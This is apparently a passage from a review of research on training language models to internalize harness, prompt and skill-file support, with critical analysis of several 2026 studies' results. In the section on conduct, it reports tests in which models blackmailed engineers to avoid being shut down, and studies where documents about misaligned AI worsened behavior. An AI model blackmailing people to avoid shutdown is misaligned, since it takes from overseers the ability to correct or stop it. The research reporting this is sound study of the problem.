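The trained model averaged 2.6 points more than the untrained model with the specialized harness. This difference is too small to mean much, since the tests had only 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 groups of app tasks and 100 molecules. Its lead over the controls is larger. Reviews made without the notes gave a much lower average, so the benefit did not come simply from having a stronger model correct a weaker one.

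Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions gave even lower scores, 20.0% on spreadsheets and 32.1% on apps. On chemistry, a reviewer with access to the correct answers raised success during practice to 98.6%, but the model trained on those trajectories solved only 15% of the test. Wood, Bruner and Ross wrote that a good demonstration often finishes what the child has half done. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument for corrections that start from the smaller model's own attempt. That argument fits the app tasks, where the reviewer replaced 15% of responses. On chemistry, the reviewer replaced 88% of responses and wrote 94% of the text, which is closer to doing the task for the smaller model.

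### Routines that remained

Ye and colleagues also looked for the harness's routines in the trained model's trajectories. They wrote an automatic detector for each routine and selected the test tasks on which the untrained model followed that routine with the specialized harness but not without it. Across the 28 routines with at least ten such tasks, the trained model followed the routine without the harness an average of 82.3% of the time.

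| Routine | Tasks on which the trained model followed it |
|---|---|
| Look through the workbook before editing | 32 of 32 |
| Reload the saved workbook and check its cells | 17 of 17 |
| Leave pre-filled cells unchanged | 24 of 26 |
| Write computed values instead of formulas | 19 of 21 |
| Put the solution in a file called solution.py | 53 of 76 |
| Consider at least three sets of starting materials | 59 of 88 |
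| Stop repeating a call that has failed | 22 of 31 |
| Read data back after changing it in an app | 6 of 12 |
| Fetch every page of a long list | 21 of 53 |

These counts are the most direct evidence so far that an agent can keep a steady way of working after its harness is gone. The model reloaded its workbooks on new tasks without a rule requiring it. However, how often the model followed its routines did not match how well it did on the tasks. It followed the chemistry routines about 89% of the time on average but did not reach the success rate of the untrained model with the harness. Checking that no atoms are missing, for example, does not ensure that the chosen reaction is right. The model followed the app routines only 58% of the time, yet app tasks had the largest gain in success.

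The counts probably overstate what the training added. The untrained model scores zero on these tasks because the researchers chose tasks where it had not followed the routine. On a second run, it would probably follow some of them by chance. The researchers also did not apply the detectors to the controls, so nobody knows how many routines a model would pick up from its own successes.

Some of the surviving routines are arbitrary or useful only in this setting. The file name solution.py, for example, is arbitrary. Writing computed values into a spreadsheet suits a test that reads the cells, but an accountant who later changes a price will want a formula that updates the total. A developer could delete the preference for computed values for that customer while it was in a harness.

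### Training a model toward its assisted self

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, do without recorded demonstrations. In their method, OPHSD (on-policy harness self-distillation), a model answers a question alone while the same model also works on it inside a harness. A frozen copy of the original model reads what the harness produced and gives its probabilities for each next piece of the unaided answer. Training moves the unaided model toward those probabilities by minimizing

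KL(p₀(· | C, y_<n) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<n)),

averaged over the answer. Here x is the question, C the context that the harness has built, y_<n the answer so far, p₀ the frozen model and p_θ the model in training. This is the on-policy distillation described earlier, except that a working procedure replaces the fixed prompt. (The formula puts the teacher first, although the paper calls it reverse KL, the usual name for the opposite order.)

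In one of the tests, LawBench, the model predicts criminal charges from a case description. The harness finds five similar past cases with their charges, and the model drafts an answer. The harness then finds five cases with the same charge and five with different ones, and the model keeps or revises its draft. The researchers used the same harness to sort chemical reactions from the USPTO collection into ten types. Harness-Zero's chemistry tasks also used USPTO data, but they involved predicting starting materials.

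| Model | LawBench (F1 score) | USPTO (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 55.29 | 30.07 |
| Untrained, with harness | 60.22 | 79.02 |
| Reinforcement learning without harness | 62.44 | 90.01 |
| Self-distillation from correct answers | 64.25 | 88.01 |
| OPHSD, alone | 69.51 | 90.81 |

On USPTO, the trained model scored 60.74 points higher than the untrained one, but reinforcement learning without the harness produced all but 0.80 points of that gain. Much of the harness's value there probably came from the labeled examples it supplied, and a model that trains on 10,000 labeled reactions can learn the ten types without being shown examples each time. On LawBench, OPHSD scored 7 points higher than reinforcement learning and 5 points higher than self-distillation from correct answers, so the harness seems to have added something. Each score is a method's best from about 20 tests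 during training, which inflates all the results, especially for methods whose scores fluctuated most. Putting the harness back lowered OPHSD's scores on both tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for traces of the procedure in the reasoning the model wrote without it. They used GPT-4o to judge whether this reasoning cited at least one specific past case as evidence, checking 40 cases per task. The model trained with OPHSD did so in 7.5% of cases on each task early in training, and in 97.5% of LawBench cases and 90% of USPTO cases by the end. The models trained by the other two methods ended between 2.5% and 7.5%.

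The model therefore kept arguing from precedent after it lost access to the case collection. It could no longer look up the cases it cited, and GPT-4o did not check whether they existed. The model may have remembered some from training and invented others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it learned the form of the harness's reasoning rather than the contents of the collection. On USPTO this form brought little benefit, since the model trained by reinforcement learning cited a precedent in only one case out of 40 and was almost as accurate. A reader could easily mistake an invented precedent for evidence.

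In mathematics, the harness had the model write a plan before solving each problem. The trained model solved 69.5% of competition problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 66.6% after reinforcement learning. For the untrained model, the paper reports success on single attempts, 25.6% without the harness and 43.5% with it, so these results do not show how much of the harness's benefit the trained model kept without it.

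### Skills that a model writes for itself

SKILL0 starts with a set of ready-made skill files. In Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, the model writes its own. It tries a task four times without help, and then writes four candidate skills based on what went right or wrong. The researchers estimate the value of each candidate without playing the game again. They calculate how much the skill would have changed the probability of what the model did. If d is the average change in log-probability for one attempt, the value of a skill after a mixture of successes and failures is

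U = ½ (mean d over successes) − ½ (mean d over failures).

A good skill makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. If the best candidate skill has a positive value, the model gets that skill for four more attempts. Otherwise, it makes those attempts without help. Reinforcement learning uses all eight attempts.

A preliminary experiment gives a reason for withholding help. Skills improved the model's results on average when it solved a task in fewer than half of its unaided attempts, but made them worse when it already succeeded in most of them. Educational psychologists found a similar reversal when they gave worked examples to students who already knew the material.

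The trained models outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks without using skills, scoring 94.8% against 85.6% on ALFWorld, for example. To show that the model had absorbed the skills, Zhong and colleagues later retested it without them on training tasks where they had helped early on.

| Benchmark | Rise in success without skills (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 19.7 | 0.0 to 39.5 |
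| ALFWorld | 29.6 | 20.4 to 38.9 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 65.0 | 56.0 to 73.5 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 16.6 | 10.7 to 22.5 |

These gains were measured without a control group. The model kept training between the two tests, so it would probably have improved on these tasks even if it had never seen a skill. Choosing tasks on which skills had helped also favors tasks where the unaided attempts happened to go badly, and scores on such tasks tend to rise on a second test. A suitable control group would be tasks on which the model was equally weak at the start but got no skill.

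The closest thing to a control is a version that learned to write skills but never used them in its attempts. It scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, while the full method scored 94.8% and 45.1%. Using the skills therefore added 4.5 points on ALFWorld and 3.6 on WebShop. The ALFWorld gain amounts to about six of the 134 test tasks, and only half of the full method's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning.

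### Carrying a routine to new kinds of task

Dou and colleagues tested more widely, on six benchmarks that were not part of training, because a model that checks spreadsheets after practicing on spreadsheets may have learned a narrow rule. Their method, EvoIn, also begins by having an AI agent improve the harness, separately for each of 23 kinds of task, most of which involve long documents. The model being trained, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solves tasks with the improved harness, and the researchers keep only the fully correct trajectories. Another model, GLM-5.2, rewrites these to remove mentions of the harness's instructions. For instance, a "mandatory" first step of surveying the document becomes the model's own decision to look at its structure. The researchers rerun each rewritten trajectory in the original harness to check that it works, and then train Qwen on it.

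| Model, tested in the original harness | Familiar tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.96% | 18.99% |
| Trained on successes from the original harness | 37.83% | 18.36% |
| Trained without the rewriting | 45.00% | 19.67% |
| EvoIn | 46.83% | 28.20% |

The second row is a good control because it has the same number of examples and the same kinds of task. The control accounts for less than 2 of the 10.87 points gained on familiar tasks and none of the gain on the new benchmarks. Rewriting made little difference on familiar tasks. On the new benchmarks, the model trained without rewriting did little better than the untrained model and kept citing instructions from the removed harness.

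Some of the routines also depend on the situation. In one, the agent checks a document's length, then reads it in full if it is short or searches it if it is long. Applying such a rule sensibly to unfamiliar documents is closer to coherence than repeating a fixed command.

The source of the ability to transfer is less clear. When Dou and colleagues had the Qwen model improve the harness and rewrite the trajectories itself, it still reached 42.04% on familiar tasks but only 18.90% on the new benchmarks. This version had about half as many training examples, so it may have needed more of them, or transfer may depend on better harnesses and rewriting from stronger models.

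### How much the support contributed

The table gives retained shares for three of these methods. In the last column, the share is calculated after subtracting the control's gain. The control is the model that never saw a skill file for SKILL0, the model trained on its own successes for Harness-Zero, and reinforcement learning without the harness for OPHSD.

| Method and task | Support's gain before training (points) | Retained share | Share beyond the control |
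|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, ALFWorld | 6.2 | 11.3 | 1.45 |
| Harness-Zero, spreadsheets | 8.0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Harness-Zero, apps | 21.4 | 1.50 | 0.42 |
| Harness-Zero, chemistry | 26.0 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| OPHSD, LawBench | 4.9 | 2.88 | 1.43 |
| OPHSD, USPTO | 49.0 | 1.24 | 0.02 |

On average across its three kinds of task, Harness-Zero has a retained share of 1.14, or 0.69 beyond the control.

The shares are largest where the support had helped little, because a small denominator inflates the result. In the three cases where the support added more than 20 points, the share beyond the control is between 0.02 and 0.62. But some controls were harder to beat than others. On USPTO, reinforcement learning already got 90% right, which left OPHSD little room to do better.

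In SkillScaffold, giving the model skills before training raised its ALFWorld score only from 35.6% to 36.8% and lowered its WebShop score from 16.1% to 13.4%. SKILL0's files added 6 points to the untrained model's score and 9 points to the trained model's lead over its control. Skills that barely help an untrained model can still help in reinforcement learning if they lead to a few more successful attempts for the model to learn from.

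## What models fail to absorb, and what happens when the support returns

The agents in those experiments mostly learned routines, such as reloading a saved workbook or planning before calculating. Other harnesses run a search by calling a model many times, tracking what it has tried, and going back when an attempt fails. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, studied whether a model can learn to do without this kind of harness, and in most of their tests a model of the same size could not.

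### Students that could not copy a search

Gai and colleagues began with tiny networks of about 680,000 weights and two tasks. One was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, closing every bracket in the right order. The other was a small version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box onto a target on a five-by-five grid. A trained network first did the tasks inside a harness. A student network of the same size then trained on the records of that work and had to do the tasks without the harness.

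One harness backtracks. After each step that the network proposes, the harness compares the network's chance of finishing correctly before the step, V(s), with its chance afterwards, V(s, a). It takes the step back with probability

max(ε, 1 − V(s, a) ÷ V(s)),

where ε is a small minimum. If a push toward a corner cuts the chance of success from 60% to 15%, the harness undoes it three times out of four. Another harness, for Sokoban only, uses a standard method called A* search. It keeps a list of positions, ranks each by the moves made so far plus the box's distance from the target, and explores the best one next. The network only suggests two moves from each position.

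With A* search, the network solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Students that started from the original network scored close to what it scored without a harness, and students that started from scratch did worse. Training on 20 times as many records barely helped. Larger students did better, and with backtracking in Sokoban, the largest outperformed the original network with its harness. With A* search, larger students narrowed the gap from 65 percentage points to 13 but did not close it.

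Gai and colleagues also report that a student can match a simpler harness without being larger. This harness deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker finds an error. Their figures support the claim only weakly. On familiar bracket strings, the network scored 94.7% alone and 99.6% with a perfect checker. The best student scored 97.0%, so it retained about half of the harness's gain. When the four kinds of bracket came in unfamiliar proportions, the network scored 65.0% alone and 87.3% with the checker, and the best student scored 68.0%, retaining about a tenth of the gain.

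In an arithmetic task with 20 operations, writing out more steps closed the gap between how networks performed alone and with a harness. Researchers trained each network to write a set number of the solution's first steps and then the answer. The harness sampled 16 candidates for each next step and checked them against the correct one. Networks that wrote few steps did far worse alone than with the harness, but those that wrote 19 or 20 did equally well without it. However, these networks never trained on the harness's records, and a search can add little when a network already writes every step correctly. The result is therefore better evidence that written steps help than that the networks internalized the harness.

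The same gap appeared with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The harness has the model write several solutions independently, then write a new solution from each group of them, repeating until one remains. The model solved about 31% of problems alone and 43.6% with a harness that made 85 calls. A student trained to write out the whole process in one go reached about 36%, a retained share of 0.4. The student kept most of the benefit of small harnesses, but additional calls improved the harness's results without improving the student's.

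Training more of the same model's weights made little difference. A student with 4 billion weights instead of 1.7 billion outperformed the harness, but the larger model may also have started out better at mathematics. Showing that size helped it absorb the procedure would require comparing it with an equally large model trained on ordinary solutions.

Some records are too long for a model to learn from. Gai and colleagues put a similar harness around QED-Nano, a small model that other researchers had trained to write olympiad proofs. Versions of the harness with five to seven calls brought no clear improvement. A version with 40 calls did, but its records ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once.

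### Easy steps that are hard to combine

Gai and colleagues also prove that some harnesses can do tasks that no student of a certain kind can learn. Their example is finding a path in a graph, which is like a city with N junctions connected by one-way streets. Given a table that shows which junctions have a street running directly to which others, the problem is to decide whether a driver can get from junction s to junction t.

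The model only has to look up single streets in the table, which is easy. The harness starts at s, uses the model to find every junction that a driver can reach directly from there, and adds these to a list. It then repeats this from each new junction until it finds no more. If streets run from s to a and b, from b to c, and from c to t, the list grows by a and b, then c, then t. This takes at most N² lookups and enough memory to mark the junctions already reached.

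Without the harness, the student has to answer from the whole table. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it writes, however large the city. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such shallow computation can solve. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine could solve with very little memory if it always guessed the right next step. The theorem assumes that at least one problem in NL lies outside TC⁰, which theorists widely believe but have not proved. If that is true, no student with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every city.

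Letting the student write a little reasoning before it answers does not help. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the reasoning is 20 zeros and ones. There are 1,024², or about a million, such texts, and a shallow circuit can check them all at once to find the one the student would write. The student is therefore still no more powerful than such a circuit. The same argument works whenever the length of the reasoning grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. It fails for longer reasoning, and a student that can write out the whole search may be able to do everything the harness did.

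The theorem offers only a limited explanation of the experiments. It concerns every possible city as cities grow without limit, so a student could still be right about all the small ones. The Sokoban students also wrote out the entire search before giving their moves, and the mathematics students wrote out all the attempts, so their reasoning was not short. They may have failed because small networks copy long records badly, or because they trained on the harness's records instead of their own attempts, the problem that on-policy methods address. Training the same students on-policy would help separate these explanations.

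### Why Harness-Zero succeeded

Harness-Zero's trained model did slightly better on average than the untrained model with its specialized harness. This does not contradict these results, because the trained model kept a minimal harness that let it run commands, read the results, and go on reasoning over many turns. If a task needed a search, the model could write a program to do it. The theorem's limit applies to a student that answers after a short text, so it does not apply here. Many of the specialized harness's routines were also easy to carry out. For example, the untrained model was able to compare two workbooks but did not do so at the right moment.

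The kind of training records also mattered. When Ye and colleagues trained the model on its own records from the specialized chemistry harness, much as Gai and colleagues did, its score without that harness stayed at 12%. Training on a stronger model's records from the same harness lowered the score to 3%, and the trained model kept trying to call tools it no longer had. Only training on corrections written for the minimal harness raised the score, to 30%.

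A single model trained on all three kinds of task kept less overall than models trained on one kind each. It scored 47.0% on spreadsheets, slightly better than the model trained on spreadsheets alone, but 39.3% on apps instead of 58.9% and 21.0% on chemistry instead of 30.0%. Ye and colleagues think more data and a better mixture would narrow these gaps. A small model might also lack the capacity to hold all the routines, which could be tested by repeating the training with a larger one.

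Training cannot put live information, such as today's exchange rate or the current contents of a shared folder, into a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that the unassisted model sees only the question, so it can keep only what it could work out from the question and what it already knows. It can learn to plan, to check a result, or to compare a case with earlier ones it remembers. It might also learn when to look up live information, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

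As a check before training, they suggest running the harness without its extra information. If most of the benefit remains, it comes from the procedure, and training has a good chance of transferring it to the model. Ye and colleagues add that some of a harness's work, such as managing what stays in the context, is hard to turn into responses a model could imitate.

### From one harness to another

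A model that has learned to work without one harness may later have to work in a different one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, warns that training in a single harness may tie a model's strategies to the details of that harness. Xiaomi therefore trains the model across many small harnesses. It avoids full commercial harnesses because they contain many rules that the reward for completing the task does not measure, and a model can learn to ignore such rules.

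Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested whether training a model in several harnesses helps it in one it has never used. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from examples, and trained it by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts at 183 programming tasks in four harnesses. They then tested it on 500 other tasks, in the same four harnesses and in an unfamiliar minimal one.

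They also compared two ways of judging an attempt. Their form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with others at the same task, using

A = (r − μ) ÷ (σ + ε),

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, μ and σ are the average and spread of r in the comparison group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive A become more probable. Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another. If the group includes only attempts from the same harness, A is always zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. If the group includes both harnesses, the model learns from the successes, but it may pick up habits that work only with the first harness's tools.

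Neither choice helped much. In the familiar harnesses, the model's success rate rose by 0.48 percentage points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled ones. In the unfamiliar harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, well within chance. The harness mattered far more. Averaged over all versions of the model, success ranged from 2.14% in the Aider harness to 9.27% in OpenHands. The model's mix of searching, editing and testing also differed at least 59 times as much between harnesses as it did before and after reinforcement learning in the same harness.

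The training taught the model very little that could have transferred, so this result does not show that learned order fails to transfer. Success rates were below 10%, so the results may also not apply to stronger models. Le and colleagues did not train a comparison model in a single harness, so they could not tell whether a variety of harnesses helped. EvoIn, the method that trained a model on rewritten records, raised scores on new kinds of task by 9 points, but the harness stayed the same in those tests.

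Stronger models also depend on their harness, though this may not show in how many tasks they solve. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two newer models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate differed between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, but the amount of text it processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### From trained cases to general conduct

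Rules of conduct raise the same problem, because developers can train a model on only some of the situations it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from tests with fictional dilemmas, in which models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on similar cases improved their scores on the tests but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior on the tests to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting under threat.

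Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped. Like the child who knows why she checks her subtraction, a model that has learned the reasons for a rule may apply it to more cases. But the improvement may also have come from the advice and the documents covering a wider range of situations.

Other attempts to teach conduct through documents have had mixed results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on invented documents about a specification of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

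OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the model behaved much the same whether the documents had described aligned or misaligned AI. The results may differ because Li and colleagues followed the documents with alignment training, which the documents could influence, while OpenAI followed them with reasoning training.

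### Putting the prompt back

Wang and colleagues restored the prompt to models that had learned, through on-policy distillation, to work without it. In eight of the 14 combinations of model and task they tried, this lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

Before training, Llama 3.2 3B scored 60.0% alone and 73.2% with a prompt on medical multiple-choice questions. After training, it scored 74.8% alone, a retained share of 1.12, so training would look completely successful in a removal test. But restoring the prompt lowered the score to 65.3% and turned 15.7% of the model's correct answers wrong, a share the paper calls *harm*.

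The training objective covers only the answers the student gives without the prompt. Training also changes the answers it gives with the prompt, because the student uses the same weights for both, and nothing in the objective corrects those changes. Suppose a prompt makes a model consider rare diseases that it would otherwise overlook, and training makes it consider them without the prompt. When the prompt returns, the model may give rare diseases too much weight and choose one where a common disease is right. Other prompts may cause harm in different ways.

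An obvious solution is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the medical questions with a larger Llama model, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training and then slowly recovered. Their own remedy, No-Context Anchoring, instead uses the student's unprompted answer as a fixed reference. To the usual loss, it adds

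β · KL(g(· | x) ‖ g(· | x, c)),

where x is the task, c the prompt, g the student, and β the weight of the added term, usually 0.5. Training adjusts only the prompted side of this term. The student learns from the teacher how to answer without the prompt, and from itself to give the same answer with it.

Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers or games won, first without the prompt and then with it. FrozenLake is a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. The teacher in the last row was a model with 4 billion weights.

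| Task and student | Before training | After training | After training with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0 → 73.2 | 74.8 → 65.3 | 74.7 → 75.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 → 43.0 | 51.8 → 40.6 | 51.3 → 50.5 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 → 75.8 | 63.8 → 52.6 | 69.5 → 65.4 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 → 10.9 | 73.4 → 86.5 | 74.5 → 70.1 |

The remedy reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. It backfired in the last row, where the prompt was still useful after training, because teaching the student to answer as if the prompt were absent also taught it to do without help it still needed. In the third row, ordinary training did a different kind of damage. It left Qwen3-4B slightly worse at FrozenLake without the prompt and much worse with it, so the model had lost something it could do before.

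The harm figures for the games are less reliable than those for the medical questions. The model played each game once with the prompt and once without, choosing its moves partly at random. A model that wins about half its games would lose some of the games it had won if it played them again, even if the prompt had no effect. This does not bias the falls in the overall win rate. On the medical questions, the model always gave its most probable answer, so random choice of answers cannot explain the 15.7%. However, Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, and another run might have given somewhat different figures.

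On a task of recognizing harmful content, larger students, with 4 and 8 billion weights, were harmed more than one with 1.7 billion. The larger students also wrote longer answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this gave small differences between the prompted and unprompted answers more room to build up.

### When a harness interferes

Returning a whole harness can also lower a model's score. A model trained with OPHSD, Zhao and colleagues' method, sorted 90.81% of chemical reactions correctly alone but only 83.62% with the harness back. Wang and colleagues ran the method again and found a smaller drop, from about 86.7% to 83.0%. On the legal task, the score fell from 69.51 to 68.41, and in mathematics it hardly changed. In chemistry, the untrained model had scored only 79.02% with the harness, so training had not made the model worse at using it, but the harness had become less useful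 than what the model had learned.

One legal case shows how this can happen. Two men fought with a third, who had heart disease, and the fight set off a heart attack that killed him later that day. The right charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model named both negligent homicide and intentional injury. When the harness was restored, it retrieved the five most similar cases, all of which involved intentional injury. Its second search was supposed to find cases that challenged the draft answer, but it returned unrelated crimes such as trespass and theft. Given this one-sided evidence, the model named only intentional injury.

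A harness can also become unhelpful when developers replace the model. Anthropic's engineers found this when they removed parts of their harnesses for newer models. Ye and colleagues tested it more systematically by building harnesses around the failures of Qwen3.5-9B and giving them, unchanged, to two much stronger models. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the minimal harness and with the specialized one, before any training.

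| Model | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.0 → 39.0 | 26.8 → 48.2 | 12.0 → 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0 → 77.0 | 75.0 → 91.1 | 31.0 → 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 → 84.0 | 96.4 → 94.6 | 50.0 → 66.0 |

On each kind of task, the strongest model gained no more than the weakest, and usually much less. The only loss, GPT-5.6 Sol's on apps, was one of 56 groups of tasks and could easily be chance. In the table, the benefit therefore shrinks as ability rises but does not clearly reverse. When a second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the first one's work, using the same guidance but deciding for itself when to step in, the success rate on apps stayed at 96.4%.

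A harness can also hinder a weak model. Claude Code, which has many general-purpose tools, lowered Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on apps from 26.8% to 10.7%. The colored cards similarly confused some of Leont'ev's five-year-olds.

These results resemble expertise reversal in students, most closely in the legal case, where the harness supplied material that the model could not easily ignore and that displaced its own better reasoning. But researchers usually test what students have learned after the guidance ends, while the return test measures performance with the support present. The usual explanation for people, an overloaded working memory, has no clear counterpart in a model that goes wrong because its training never covered prompted answers.

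Wang's and Zhao's models also differ from knowledgeable students in that they became capable by learning from the same support that later hindered them. A better comparison would use a model that became equally capable without that support. Zhao and colleagues already had one, trained by reinforcement learning without the harness, which scored 90.01% on the chemical reactions. If adding the harness lowered that model's score as much as it lowered OPHSD's, the model's ability would be enough to explain the harm. Otherwise, training on the harness's output would be the more likely cause.

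## Detecting internalized behavior in a model

A harness rule is easy to inspect. A developer can read Harness-Zero's rule against changing pre-filled spreadsheet cells, search the logs for each time it blocked the agent, and run the same tasks with the rule off to see what it contributes. Once a model has been trained to leave those cells alone by itself, the behavior has no written rule, log entries, or off switch. The developer can then examine only what the model writes, the probabilities it assigns to text, and its weights and activations.

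### References to a skill file that is gone

A model's output sometimes names the source of an internalized behavior. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization*, Liu and colleagues had two Qwen models do tasks with a skill file, kept the successful trajectories, and trained the models on them with the file removed. On new tasks without the file, 12.2% to 46.0% of trajectories cited the missing guidance when training had adjusted all the models' weights, and up to 79.8% did when it had adjusted only a small added set of weights. In a task that involved finding a lamp, one model's output began, "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp".

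The untrained models cited absent guidance in at most 1.5% of trajectories, so a citation like this is good evidence that a model trained on work done with a skill file. It is a poor guide to why the model acts as it does now, because models trained on data without the citations also went to the desk, explaining that lamps are usually on desks or side tables. The citation can also mislead an engineer who wants to change the behavior. A child who says "Dad told me to check" when her father is out is reporting a memory, but the model writes as if the instructions were still in its context. An engineer who looks for the file will find nothing to edit.

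Most trajectories contained no citation, although the models had trained only on work done with the skill. Yet a model trained on 773 successes achieved with the skill solved 82.5% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 54.7% for a model trained on the same number achieved without it. A lack of citations is therefore not evidence that a model has internalized nothing. The citation rates also depend on what counts as a citation. Liu and colleagues included strategy names that only the skill file could have supplied, such as "Destination First Policy". Counting only explicit claims about absent guidance lowers the range from 12.2–46.0% to 2.8–34.75%.

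Telling the model not to mention the skill while it produces training examples can increase references to text that is removed before training. On 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, this instruction raised the share of trajectories with such references from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because some trajectories mentioned the instruction itself, which is also removed.

Cleaning the examples afterwards worked much better. Liu and colleagues trained a detector to find sentences that cite the skill, then excluded those sentences from the training objective. The sentences stayed in the examples as context, but training no longer made the model more likely to write them. The table shows the percentage of test trajectories that cited the skill and the percentage of tasks solved when training adjusted all the weights.

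| Task and model | Citations, untrained | Citations, trained | Citations, trained on cleaned data | Tasks solved, without → with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 1.5 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ALFWorld, 9B | 0.4 | 33.9 | 1.8 | 82.8 → 85.8 |
| WebShop, 4B | 0.6 | 46.0 | 3.4 | 39.2 → 41.6 |
| WebShop, 9B | 0.0 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 46.8 → 47.0 |
| ARC puzzles, 4B | 0.00 | 15.75 | 1.25 | 13.25 → 16.75 |
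| ARC puzzles, 9B | 0.00 | 37.25 | 10.25 | 27.50 → 29.50 |

The differences in tasks solved are not statistically significant. For the 4B model, cleaning excluded at most 1.21% of the tokens. Excluding the same number of random sentences on WebShop left citations at 49.4%, so the choice of sentences mattered. After 60 further updates with reinforcement learning, models trained on uncleaned data still cited the skill at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate, because a reward for finishing the task doesn't depend on whether a cited source exists.

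Cleaning the trajectories makes them more accurate, because they no longer refer to a skill file the model cannot see. It also removes the only sign in the text of where the behavior came from, so a reviewer who wants to trace it needs the developer's records of which skill files were used in training.

### How much the support still changes the probabilities

A developer who still has the skill file can measure how much it affects what the model is likely to write. For a response y to a task x, the gap that a skill s makes is

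gap = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x).

Suppose a model gives the sentence "I should clean the cup first" a probability of 20% with the skill file and 2% without it. The gap is ln(0.20/0.02), or about 2.3. If training raises the unaided probability to 10% and leaves the aided one at 20%, the gap falls to about 0.7, as it should if the model has absorbed the advice. But the gap would fall just as far if the unaided probability stayed at 2% and the aided one dropped to 4%, which would mean the model had become worse at using the file and learned nothing from it. A falling gap is evidence of internalization only if the unaided probability has risen.

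Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, measured this gap in a small model learning ALFWorld by reinforcement learning with ten written rules in its prompt. Their main method rewrites the rules as the model improves, but they kept the rules fixed for this measurement. They took 24 successful trajectories that the original model had produced with the rules, and tracked the probability the trained model assigned to that text with and without the rules. After 50 training steps, the gap between the two had fallen by 38.3%.

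They also trained a control from the same starting point without the rules. When both models worked without the rules, the one trained with them gave each token of the 24 trajectories a typical probability of about 55%, against 53% for the control. It also solved 23.0% of new tasks, against 17.7%. These differences are consistent with internalization, but the success rates varied a lot across the five runs of each model. If the published spreads are standard deviations, as in the paper's main results, the difference in success rates is only slightly larger than its standard error. Giving the rules back raised success to 34.4%, so the model had absorbed only part of their benefit. The 24 trajectories also came from just two game files, and 16 of them were from a single task, putting a credit card on a shelf.

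A gap near zero has its own ambiguity. Wang and colleagues, who restored prompts to models trained to work without them, show that the probabilities limit how much a prompt can change accuracy:

|accuracy with prompt − accuracy without| ≤ √(KL/2),

where KL is the average divergence between the model's whole answers without and with the prompt. If it is 0.02, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. This guarantees that the prompt no longer matters much, but a model that has simply learned to ignore the prompt would also pass.

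An average over a whole response can hide where a skill has its effect. In an illustrative solution to a mathematics problem in *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (2026), the skill hardly changed the probabilities of formulaic text but changed them most around the choice of which inequality to use. The paper does not treat this one solution as evidence of a general pattern. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a model could match its skill-assisted predictions on nearly every token and still not have learned to make the decision the skill was meant to teach.

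The probability gap also cannot show whether a sentence cites the skill. If a skill advises looking inside a container, it makes a sentence proposing that step more probable whether or not the sentence mentions the skill. When Liu and colleagues used only probability gaps to find citations in the smaller model's attempts at ARC puzzles, just 2.5% of the sentences they flagged were citations. Adding the model's internal state for each sentence, which reflects the sentence's content, raised this to 53%.

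*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a similar method, which compares a model's text, token probabilities and internal states with and without a retrieved document to detect whether the document was in the model's training data. The paper calls the result a diagnostic signal and does not offer it as a way to verify the source of an individual answer.

### A circuit for silent multiplication

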